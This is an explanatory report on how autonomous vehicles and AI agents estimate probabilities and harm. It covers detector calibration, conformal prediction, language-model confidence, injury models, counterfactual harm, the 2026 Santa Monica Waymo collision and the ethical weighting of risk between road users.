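Neural networks became known for overconfidence in 2017, when Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the average confidence of LeNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, matched its accuracy, while that of ResNet, a much deeper network, was well above its accuracy. Newer networks classified images more accurately, but their confidence was a less reliable estimate of how often they were right. Guo and colleagues linked the change to the newer networks' size and how they were trained, but could not explain it.

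They also recommended a simple repair called temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax converts them to probabilities. If two classes have raw scores of 4 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 98%, but a temperature of 2 lowers it to 88%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the network makes the same classifications with less confidence. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits labelled examples kept out of training.

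Detectors for driving still need such corrections. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration error of a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on recordings of city driving. Without correction, the error was 8.6 percentage points for the camera detector and 15.5 for the lidar detector. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits a rising step function from stated to corrected confidence, reduced these errors to 3.0 and 1.9 when fitted separately for each class of object. A single correction for all classes left errors of 7.5 and 9.9.

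### Right on average, wrong at night

These results differ because errors in different groups can cancel out. The same can happen across lighting conditions. In an invented example, a car's classifier gives each of 10,000 objects a 0.2% chance of being a person, and 20 of them, exactly 0.2%, are people. The calibration error is therefore zero. But all 20 people are among the 1,000 objects that the car saw at night, so the actual rate at night was 2%, ten times the estimate.

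| | Objects | Stated chance of a person | People | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 0.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Night | 1,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 0.2% |

At night the classifier's estimate is ten times too low, enough to make the car in the earlier example drive on when it should brake. The Brier score also barely reflects this error. If the classifier instead gave 2% at night and zero by day, the score would improve by less than 2%, because people are so rare in the data that they hardly affect the average.

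Neither temperature scaling nor any other correction that uses only the stated probability can solve this problem. Objects seen by day and by night get the same stated probability of 0.2%, so a correction that raises one raises the other equally. The system needs another input, such as the light level, and engineers need to check the record for day and night separately.

However, they cannot keep dividing the record into smaller groups. Suppose they have only 100 objects recorded on wet nights near a school. Even if 2% of such objects are people, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 is a person. The estimate of 0.2% would then look too cautious, when it is actually ten times too low. There may be the least data for the conditions where checking a car's probabilities matters most.

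### When use differs from training

Engineers fit a network and its corrections to past data. If the car later encounters different weather, streets or people, a change called distribution shift, how well its scores match the facts may change too. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that calibration often breaks down after such a shift. A detector can become overconfident or underconfident, and the error may vary by class, object size and region.

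Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their detectors on sensor data with ten kinds of simulated corruption, each at three levels of severity. Before correction, the errors rose to 13.0 points for the camera and 22.5 for lidar. The per-class corrections still helped, but they had been fitted to the detectors' overconfidence on good data and left errors of 7.4 and 7.1 points, more than twice the earlier figure for the camera and almost four times that for lidar.

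Their own method corrects the confidence more strongly the less the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects from training. Under the simulated corruptions, this lowered the error by only about 0.2 points for each detector. When they trained the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, it lowered the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points. The approach is promising, but most of the error caused by corrupted sensor data remains.

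Path predictions have received less scrutiny. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), another review, concludes that current systems often overstate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new and complex ones. A car using such predictions would leave too much room on a quiet road and too little at a chaotic junction. Better calibration can improve driving. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that planners succeeded more often in simulated scenes when the predicted spread of positions matched the actual spread, though their routes were somewhat longer. It also reports that smaller errors in predicted position did not necessarily help.

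Another common method is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that differ only in their random starting points, and compare their outputs. If the networks disagree about an object, they probably lack the information to classify it, and another look might help. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried ensembles of six and found calibration errors of 9.1 and 16.0 points, slightly worse than for a single network. This was partly because, in crowded scenes, the software that matched up the six sets of detections merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers into one. An ensemble might do better at a task that doesn't require matching, but its networks learn from the same data and can share blind spots. For example, six networks trained only on daytime images of pedestrians may confidently agree on the wrong label for a shape at night.

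### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a region that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability, and this guarantee doesn't require the network's own probabilities to be right. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) explains that a robot might need this because a region that holds 90% of the predicted probability may not contain 90% of actual outcomes. The robot can collide while following a plan that looked safe if the region contains far fewer, or may be too cautious to get anywhere if it contains far more.

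Suppose engineers want a circle that will contain a cyclist three seconds from now with 90% probability. They take 999 past predictions for cases not used in training and measure how far each was from the cyclist's actual position. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and use the 900th as the radius of a circle around the next prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when added to the list, so the chance that it is no larger than the radius is at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the circle will be larger.

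The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Using 999 consecutive moments from one drive generally breaks it too, because those moments resemble one another more than they resemble tomorrow's traffic. The car's own driving can also break it, because cyclists may react if the car plans around the circles and drives closer to them.

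The guarantee is also only an average over all cases, like the 0.2% in the day-and-night example. If nine cases in ten occur by day, the circles could contain the cyclist 95% of the time by day and 45% of the time at night, and still average 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies the method to vehicle paths, with this kind of average coverage as the target at each future moment separately. If the regions at five moments each contain the vehicle 90% of the time, it could stay inside all five only half the time, because the misses might never coincide. Engineers can widen the regions to cover the whole path, but this leaves the car less room to plan in.

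### Hazards that receive no probability

Calibration figures for detectors also leave out the objects that a detector misses, because they cover only those it reports. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One detector, YOLO11m, had a calibration error of 2.1 points on clear days and 1.4 points at night, so its confidence was if anything more accurate at night. But it found only 36% of the people in the night scenes, compared with 55% in the clear ones. The night scenes come from a different collection of images, so darkness may not account for the whole drop.

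Other detectors also lost calibration. DETR, which has a different design, already had an error of 44 points on clear days, and this rose to 58 at night. Low figures such as YOLO11m's also need some caution. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that detectors produce many detections with confidence near zero, which is a drawback for this measure. A detector can correctly give low confidence to thousands of spurious boxes, and these can outweigh its errors on the boxes that matter. The review also notes that a missed object has no confidence score, so the calculation cannot include it.

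Engineers can make a detector report more objects by lowering its confidence threshold, but they usually set this threshold on data similar to the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that did this and points out that neither method guarantees any particular miss rate once conditions change.

A hazard is harder to handle when the model has no category for it. A classifier with four classes must divide its probability among those four (and perhaps "background"). It may classify a sofa that has fallen off a lorry as a car, in which case the planner avoids the sofa but may wrongly predict that it will move. If the detector treats the sofa as background, the planner receives no information about it. Measuring familiarity, as Beemelmanns and colleagues do, may help when the sofa is misclassified as a car, but the method needs a detected object.

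*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) argues that ordinary detectors leave a major gap in the safety of automated driving because they give no measure of uncertainty for areas outside their detections. A planner therefore tends to treat "no object" as "safe". The paper proposes modelling objects as random points in space to give the planner a probability that the road ahead is empty, which is closer to what it needs. However, if the training labels omit fallen sofas, the model may learn to treat the road under a sofa as empty. Lidar can detect a solid object without identifying it, which is a good reason not to rely on classification alone to determine whether an obstacle exists.

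### The stated confidence of language models

Some newer machines and software agents take their judgments from large language models, which generate text and can also give a probability on request. An agent might prompt its model for the probability that a medicine is safe for a patient, and act on the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that this answer is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. This explains how stated confidence could be wrong, but how wrong it is has to be measured.

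Calibration varies by developer among leading models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions that required research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, so it was wrong about nine times as often as its stated confidence implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. No model declined to answer, even when it did not have the answer.

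More capable models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score. Two did better than the human tester, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger model size and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

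On some tasks, a model's stated confidence does not indicate whether a particular answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying a text by its author's age. For five of them, confidence was no higher, and in some cases lower, when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a high figure mainly indicated which model had answered. This is one unusual task, but it shows a failure that adjusting the average cannot fix, because lowering every figure by 20 points would make a model less overconfident without helping an agent decide which answers to check.

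Small models, which are easier to run on a robot's own hardware, have done worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma-3-4B answered 16% of ten-option questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 78 points. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of about this size give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

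A language model's internal probabilities often give better information than the confidence it states. The model computes a probability for each word or word fragment it might produce next, and researchers can recalibrate these probabilities against a record of right and wrong answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports errors of 3 to 11 points after recalibration in four models, compared with 16 to 27 for stated confidence. Both measures helped predict when a model would decline to answer. But recalibrating an agent's estimates of the chance that its next action will hurt someone would require a record of similar actions and any injuries that followed, not just a good score on exam questions.

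## Harm estimates: how bad an outcome would be

Once a car has estimated the probability of hitting someone, it must estimate how badly the collision would hurt them. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner rates harm from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm) and multiplies it by the collision probability. It does this for many possible paths while the car is moving, so the harm model has to be fast. One formula estimates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed, and a curve fitted to American crash records converts that change into a probability of serious injury.

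### From a change of speed to an injury

For two road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, the model gives A's change of speed as

ΔvA = mB / (mA + mB) × √(vA² + vB² − 2 vA vB cos α)

where α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. For two cars that meet head-on at 10 m/s each, α is 180 degrees and the root is 20 m/s. If one car runs into the back of another while going 5 m/s faster, the root is 5 m/s. The fraction in front divides this speed between the two by mass, and the lighter party gets the larger share. The formula follows from conservation of momentum if the two move off together after the impact.

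Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (about 22 mph) hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kg. The root is then simply 10 m/s, and the changes of speed are

- pedestrian: 1,500/1,575 × 10 ≈ 9.5 m/s
- car: 75/1,575 × 10 ≈ 0.5 m/s

The pedestrian goes almost instantly from standing still to nearly the car's original speed, while the people inside feel a slight jolt. A 2,500 kg car would raise the pedestrian's change in velocity to only 9.7 m/s. Weight matters more in a collision between two cars. If a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg car meet head-on at 10 m/s each, the lighter car's velocity changes by 13.3 m/s and the heavier car's by 6.7 m/s.

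The second formula converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The coefficients come from logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome here is an injury of grade MAIS3+, which means that a person has at least one injury graded 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Trauma researchers use this scale to grade single injuries from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (currently untreatable), based mainly on the threat to life. A broken thigh bone is typically a 3. A person's MAIS is the highest grade among their injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c_area depends on where the impact falls.

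With invented coefficients of c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.4 and c_area = 0, the pedestrian in the example has a 23% chance of serious injury. If the car slows to 5 m/s before the impact, the chance is about 4%. Halving the speed removes more than four fifths of the estimated harm, so a planner that uses such a curve has a strong reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid a collision.

Because H is a probability, engineers can check its calibration. Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in simulated crashes, which can't provide this check because nobody is actually injured. The crash records, which come from a sample of police reports collected for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also have gaps. People often don't call the police after a minor collision, so the records probably overstate how often low-speed collisions cause injury.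 Police also grade injuries more coarsely than doctors do, and fitting the curve requires converting one system to the other.

Geisslinger and colleagues manually made the coefficients for impact areas symmetrical, because the crash records would otherwise have biased the model against front-seat passengers. One likely cause of the bias is that the passenger seat is often empty, so crashes on that side injure fewer people in the data, even though a passenger sitting there is no safer than the driver.

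### What the number leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude age, gender and quality of life from their harm estimates, in line with ethics committees' requirements and the law in many countries. They also exclude property damage because, they argue, injury to people must always take priority.

The model leaves out other things that the car has no information about, such as a pedestrian's brittle bones or blood-thinning medicine. It also leaves out whether an injury will lead to chronic pain or the loss of a job, which the car cannot predict. Its formula covers only the first impact, though a pedestrian may then hit the road or another vehicle, and it excludes harm other than injury, such as the terror of a near miss. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, describe harm as ranging from physical injury to loss of autonomy. An injury model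 would record no harm if a home-care robot locked a confused patient's door "for safety".

Age belongs on both lists because a car could use it to decide whose injuries matter more, for example by protecting children ahead of adults, or only to predict what a collision would do, for example by allowing for an 80-year-old's more fragile bones. Leaving age out of the model prevents both uses.

Suppose a car has to pass between a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, with a 1% chance of hitting whichever it passes more closely. A collision at that speed would seriously injure the younger person 10% of the time and the older one 30% of the time. A model that ignores age gives both the same figure, perhaps 20%, so the planner rates the two sides as equally risky. Passing closer to the older person is actually three times as likely to cause serious injury. Lundgren described this problem, in which two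 situations differ in a factor that matters but the machine cannot distinguish them.

Accounting for frailty would make the harm estimate more accurate, but the car would have to guess people's age or health from their appearance. It would also regularly pass closer to young and fit people, who could reasonably object to bearing extra risk because they are harder to injure. Designers could instead fit the injury curve to data from older people and use it for everyone. This would make the car too cautious around most pedestrians and make trips somewhat longer, but the car would not underestimate the danger to the oldest.

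### Calling one injury worse than another

Geisslinger and colleagues say they do not aim to decide whether death is worse than a life-long limiting injury. They argue that designers can link speed to severity without any ethical evaluation. That is true when the same crash happens at two speeds, because the faster one is worse on any reasonable view. But a planner also has to compare different kinds of crashes, which requires a measure of how much worse one injury is than another.

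With MAIS3+ as the outcome, a broken thigh bone and a death count the same. Suppose one path has a 50% chance of a slow collision that would cause serious injury 20% of the time, and another has a 10% chance of a fast collision that would do so 80% of the time. The risks of serious injury are 0.10 and 0.08, so the planner selects the second path. If 1 in 20 of the serious injuries is fatal in the slow collision and 1 in 4 in the fast one, the chance of a death is 0.5% on the first path and 2% on the second. The planner therefore selects the path that is four times as likely to kill, because an outcome measure that does not rank death above other serious injuries treats them as equal.

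Injuries below grade 3 do not count toward the harm estimate. A finger injury ranks low on the scale because it is rarely life-threatening, but it can end a violinist's career.

A designer could instead give each grade its own weight. The US Department of Transportation has long done this when it compares the costs and benefits of safety measures. It values preventing a grade 3 injury at 10.5% of preventing a death, and a grade 5 injury at 59.3%. If every non-fatal serious injury in the example counts as grade 3, the weighted risks are about 0.015 for the slow collision and 0.026 for the fast one, so the planner now chooses the slow one. This seems the better answer, but it depends on the judgment that one death is about as bad as ten broken thigh bones, which crash data cannot establish.

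### Worse than what?

All these figures compare a collision with no collision. In ordinary speech, harming someone usually means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A rescue robot that breaks a man's arm while pulling him out of a fire has injured him, but few people would say it harmed him overall.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, turn this idea into a formula. They choose a default action, such as leaving a patient untreated, and compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under the default:

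harm = max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken)

Benefit is the same difference the other way round. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a causal model has to supply the possibilities and their probabilities, given what did happen. It follows that

expected utility of an action = expected utility of the default + expected benefit − expected harm

A rule that maximises expected utility therefore lets a benefit to one person cancel an equal harm to another.

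Their medical example concerns a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but only the more aggressive treatment kills people who would have recovered without it. A small change makes the two measures disagree. Let the aggressive treatment cure 82% and kill 18%, and assume that its effect on a patient has nothing to do with whether they would have recovered untreated. For every 100 patients:

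| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment who would have lived without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild treatment | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Aggressive treatment | 82 | 41 | 9 |

The aggressive treatment has a better expected outcome than the mild one but also a higher expected harm. Richens and his co-authors propose multiplying expected harm by a weight and subtracting the result from expected utility. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the aggressive treatment scores 0.82 − 0.09 × weight, which is below the mild treatment's 0.80 for any weight above about 0.22.

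One objection is that a hospital using such a weight would let two more patients in every hundred die. A defender can reply that doctors have long thought it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. But many philosophers reject that distinction, and designers who use the formula must decide for themselves how much weight, if any, to give it.

It is also hard to find out how many people an action harms in this sense. A clinical trial could show that 50% of untreated patients survive and 82% of those on the aggressive treatment. The figures would be the same whether all 18 in every 100 who died on the treatment would have died anyway, which makes the harm zero, or all 18 would have lived without it. Only knowledge of how the treatment kills can narrow the range. This problem arises less often with cars, because physics usually shows fairly clearly what would have happened if the car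 had braked.

For cars, the bigger difficulty is choosing the default, because nothing in the traffic scene determines which one is correct. The night-time car from the start of the report had an expected 0.012 serious injuries from driving on and 0.005 from braking hard. If the default is to drive on, then driving on cannot harm anyone by this definition, since it leaves everyone as they would have been. Braking hard has an expected harm of 0.005, because it injures people behind who would have been safe. With a harm weight above 1.4, the car should drive on towards the possible pedestrian. If the default is to brake, the penalty applies to driving on instead, and the car should brake at any weight.

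The comparison also fails when something else would have caused the same injury. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a man down and breaks his leg a second before a falling branch would have broken it. He is no worse off than he would have been without the robot, so by the simple comparison, the robot did not harm him, even though it broke his leg.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, designed their definition for such cases. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

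- The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the baseline.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here follows Halpern's definition, which lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we change the event. The branch did not hit the man. If we hold that fixed and remove the robot, his leg is not broken, so the robot caused the injury and harmed him.

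In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring the man in the driver's seat. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him far more, but he claims that he would have avoided both if the car had alerted him. Suppose the default is that he arrives unhurt. If the only alternative was to hit the vehicle, the car did not harm him, because hitting the fence was the better outcome. If alerting him was a real alternative and he is right about his driving, the car did harm him. Under this definition, the man and the manufacturer disagree about whether those two conditions hold, which the definition does not settle.

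This definition gives a yes or no, not an amount that a planner could multiply by a probability. Beckers and his co-authors published a quantitative version in 2023. The definition also leaves people to argue over the default utility case by case. The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that no definition of harm fits all cases and that moral theory would be better off without the concept. A planner could largely follow this advice by working only with injuries and their probabilities. But after a collision, people will still ask whether the machine left someone worse off than it should have, and answering that requires a baseline.

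### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the taxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school, then turned left into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

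Waymo said that the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). On the invented injury curve used earlier, an impact at 6 mph carries about a 2% chance of serious injury and one at 14 mph about 7%. The car therefore benefited the girl compared with Waymo's modeled human driver, but harmed her compared with crossing the road safely.

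The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Even if the figure is right, it presumably assumes that a driver "in this same situation" is also travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears. Waymo's researchers have published a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. If the 14 mph comes from that model, it mainly reflects how quickly such a driver would react and is not an estimate of how fast a careful driver would have been going.

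A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed matters. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. If the Waymo car had started below about 15.9 mph (√253), the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached the girl.

The human driver starts at 17 mph and hits her at 14 mph, so braking reduces the square of the speed by only 17² − 14² = 93. A faster reaction would have left enough road to reduce it by another 160. A slower car covers less ground during the reaction delay, so at 15 mph the delay reduces the braking effect by 160 × 15/17, or about 141, instead of 160. Braking then takes 93 + 160 − 141 = 112 off the square of the speed, which gives an impact speed of √(15² − 112), or about 11 mph.

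| Driver | Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car, as the company reported | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, according to Waymo | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive human, calculated | 15 mph | 11 mph |
| Attentive human, calculated | 12 mph | 2 mph |
| Waymo car, calculated | 15 mph | stops in time |

The calculation assumes that the human brakes as hard as the car did and that the girl appears when the vehicle is at the same point on the road. It also treats "under 6" mph as exactly 6 and leaves out the girl's movement, though a slower car would have given her more time to get across. Still, it suggests that an ordinary attentive driver at 12 mph would have done better than the Waymo car did at 17 mph, and that the Waymo car, with its faster reactions, would have avoided the collision at 15 mph.

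It is less clear whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly. The car was well under the 25 mph limit at the point of impact. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, University of San Francisco researcher William Riggs said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. If the baseline is how drivers typically behave there, Waymo's comparison may even understate the car's advantage.

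However, the NTSB places the collision only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, and children are no less likely to run into the road just past the end of the zone. It was drop-off time, and the car had just dropped someone off at the school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who noticed all this would have good reason to expect a child to step out from between the cars, and to slow down before seeing one.

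The girl's conduct does not change this. Police said she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). That may matter to who was at fault, but children near a school often cross where they shouldn't, and a good prediction would account for it. The most suitable baseline is therefore a driver who is careful before the emergency and attentive during it. Compared with that driver, the car braked excellently, but its approach speed is open to question.

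The federal inquiries bear directly on the approach speed. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Waymo's written response to the agency shows that NHTSA also asked how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. The local news site Santa Monica Next reported in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the board had emphasised that the system responded within its programmed capabilities, but the board's preliminary account of 3 March 2026 contains no such assessment. A later Straits Times report, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, is mainly about a separate inquiry and mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation without giving an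 outcome.

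## Weighing risks between people

A car that moves away from a lorry and towards a cyclist shifts risk from its passengers to the cyclist. Multiplying probability by harm gives the risk to each person, but does not determine how much risk to accept for one person in order to reduce another's. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues has to make this trade-off in every situation.

### From many paths to one

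The planner repeats four steps ten times a second.

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds, with different speeds and sideways positions, and computes a risk for every road user on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a predicted collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It computes a cost for each path in the best level that contains any paths.
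4. It selects the path with the lowest cost.

A cyclist's risk changes from moment to moment along a path, and the planner keeps only the highest value. Adding up the values would count the same possible collision many times, because a cyclist who is in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later.

The planner scores each valid path on risk, mobility (how far the car falls short of its target speed or route) and comfort, so it can choose a faster path over a safer one. If no path is valid, it considers only risk. Some risk is unavoidable, because a car that avoided all risk would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

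### Four ways to count risk

The risk part of the cost combines four terms. For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ, they are

- total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- inequality: J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs / the number of pairs
- largest harm: J_M = (the largest harm H to anyone)^γ
- responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ

and the planner adds them up with weights:

risk cost = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

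Dividing total risk by n gives an average, so the term does not grow just because more people are nearby. The largest-harm term draws on the philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. This term ignores probability, and the exponent γ only scales it down to about the size of the other terms.

Suppose a car with one passenger can pass a cyclist on either of two paths, and nobody is responsible for the danger.

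| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 |
| Average risk | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Difference in risk | 0.008 | 0 |
| Largest harm | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Path 1 is better on average risk, while path 2 is better on equality and largest harm. Choosing path 2 lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.003 and raises the passenger's by 0.005. If the planner used only the first two terms, it would choose path 2 whenever the weight on equality was more than an eighth of the weight on total risk.

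Each term can lead to a bad choice when used alone. Geisslinger (2024) shows this with pairs of options in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation on the same planner. In one pair, the first option is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm. The second gives one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury and leaves the other safe. The equality term alone selects the first option because both people face the same risk. The largest-harm term alone would select an even chance of a harm of 0.8 over a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9.

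The equality term in the formula covers only the risk of a collision with the car itself, so it can leave people's total risks unequal. If a cyclist is squeezed between the car and a lorry, the planner doesn't count the danger from the lorry, and the equality term gives the cyclist no extra protection for it.

### Discounting the risk of people at fault

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped create the danger. Its value, r, ranges from 0 to just under 1. When r is 0.5, the total-risk term counts half the person's risk. In the two-path case, an r of 0.5 for the cyclist would reduce the average to 0.0035 on path 1 and 0.00525 on path 2, which makes the path that is worse for the cyclist look better than before.

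Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for assigning responsibility, r. The first is breaking traffic rules, which the planner detects by computing the area each road user can reach physically and legally. A collision outside that area increases the road user's r. The second is driving a motor vehicle, which adds a small r however the driver behaves, because motor vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The third is what each party could do to avoid the collision, so a driver who runs into the car ahead bears responsibility.

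The paper's preprint has a misprint here. It subtracts the total-risk term instead of the responsibility term, which would cancel total risk altogether. Geisslinger's dissertation has the correct term and also divides it by n. Without that division, a responsible person with r = 0.6 in a two-person case would have a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the planner could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger.

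The argument for the discount is partly fairness and partly deterrence, since pedestrians might otherwise step out in front of automated cars, knowing that the cars will stop. But the discount depends on facts that a car rarely has. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone running for their life differs morally from someone who runs into the road carelessly, though the car may be unable to tell them apart. A driver who swerves to avoid something the automated car can't detect may also seem to be at fault. In both cases, the discount would give less protection to a person who had done nothing wrong.

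### Where the weights come from

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open and say that society should agree on them. Geisslinger used an online survey to try to measure what people would choose. Unlike the Moral Machine, the survey asked about risk. Each of its nine questions offered two options, with a probability and a degree of harm for each of two unnamed people. Respondents judged from outside, without knowing which person they might be.

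Geisslinger removed people who had answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 respondents. He then calculated the weights that best fitted each person's answers. On average, these were 53% for total risk, 35% for largest harm and 12% for equality. For 81% of respondents, some set of weights fitted all nine answers. If people had answered at random, this would have been true for about 7%. The three terms therefore describe how most of these people chose, at least in these questions.

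About four fifths of the respondents were men, and most were German and fairly young. A larger sample could correct that, but the questions also used probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, while the planner typically handles risks of a few in 100,000. Someone who would accept extra total risk to avoid a 50% chance of a terrible injury might not do so at such low probabilities. Respondents also disagreed widely, especially about largest harm, and Geisslinger concedes that an average of their answers is a compromise rather than a consensus.

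The exponent γ, a technical setting, can matter as much as the weights. With the survey's weights, the planner selects path 2 in the two-path case whatever the exponent is. But if the cyclist's probability on path 1 is 0.01 instead of 0.02, the planner selects path 2 with an exponent of 7 and path 1 with an exponent of 8. An engineer who adjusted the exponent only to bring the terms to a similar size would also be deciding whether the cyclist or the passenger bears more risk.

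### The maximum acceptable risk

The planner checks each path against a cap on risk before it compares costs. If the cap in the two-path case is 0.008 per person, the planner rejects path 1, which gives the cyclist a risk of 0.010, and takes path 2 however much faster path 1 would be. But if the car's software underestimates the cyclist's probability by one percentage point, putting it at 0.01 instead of 0.02, the calculated risk falls to 0.005 and the cap no longer protects the cyclist from path 1.

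Geisslinger and colleagues point out that road authorities already set such limits indirectly, through speed limits and safe-distance rules, for example. Stating a cap lets the public debate how much risk to allow. A cap can also affect which manoeuvres a car chooses. In a simulation by Geisslinger, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap, the car overtook. With a cap of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although the software had no rule about overtaking. The planner must look far enough ahead for this to work. When it looked ahead one second instead of two, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking in advance.

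A stricter cap does not always give more protection. If the cap in the two-path case is 0.006, neither path meets it, because even path 2 gives each person a risk of 0.007. The planner then compares all the paths again on risk cost alone. If total risk is the only weighted term, the planner selects path 1, which the looser cap of 0.008 would have excluded.

A cap can also be less strict than it looks, because it applies to only one short plan at a time. An hour's drive contains 1,800 two-second stretches. If a passenger's risk were at a cap of 1 in 100,000 in every stretch, the expected harm would be 0.018 per hour. The planner defines harm as the probability of a serious injury, so this is about one serious injury in 55 hours of driving. A real car would rarely be at the cap for so long, but the rule doesn't prevent it. Designers would need a separate limit on the total risk over a journey.

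### The test in simulated traffic

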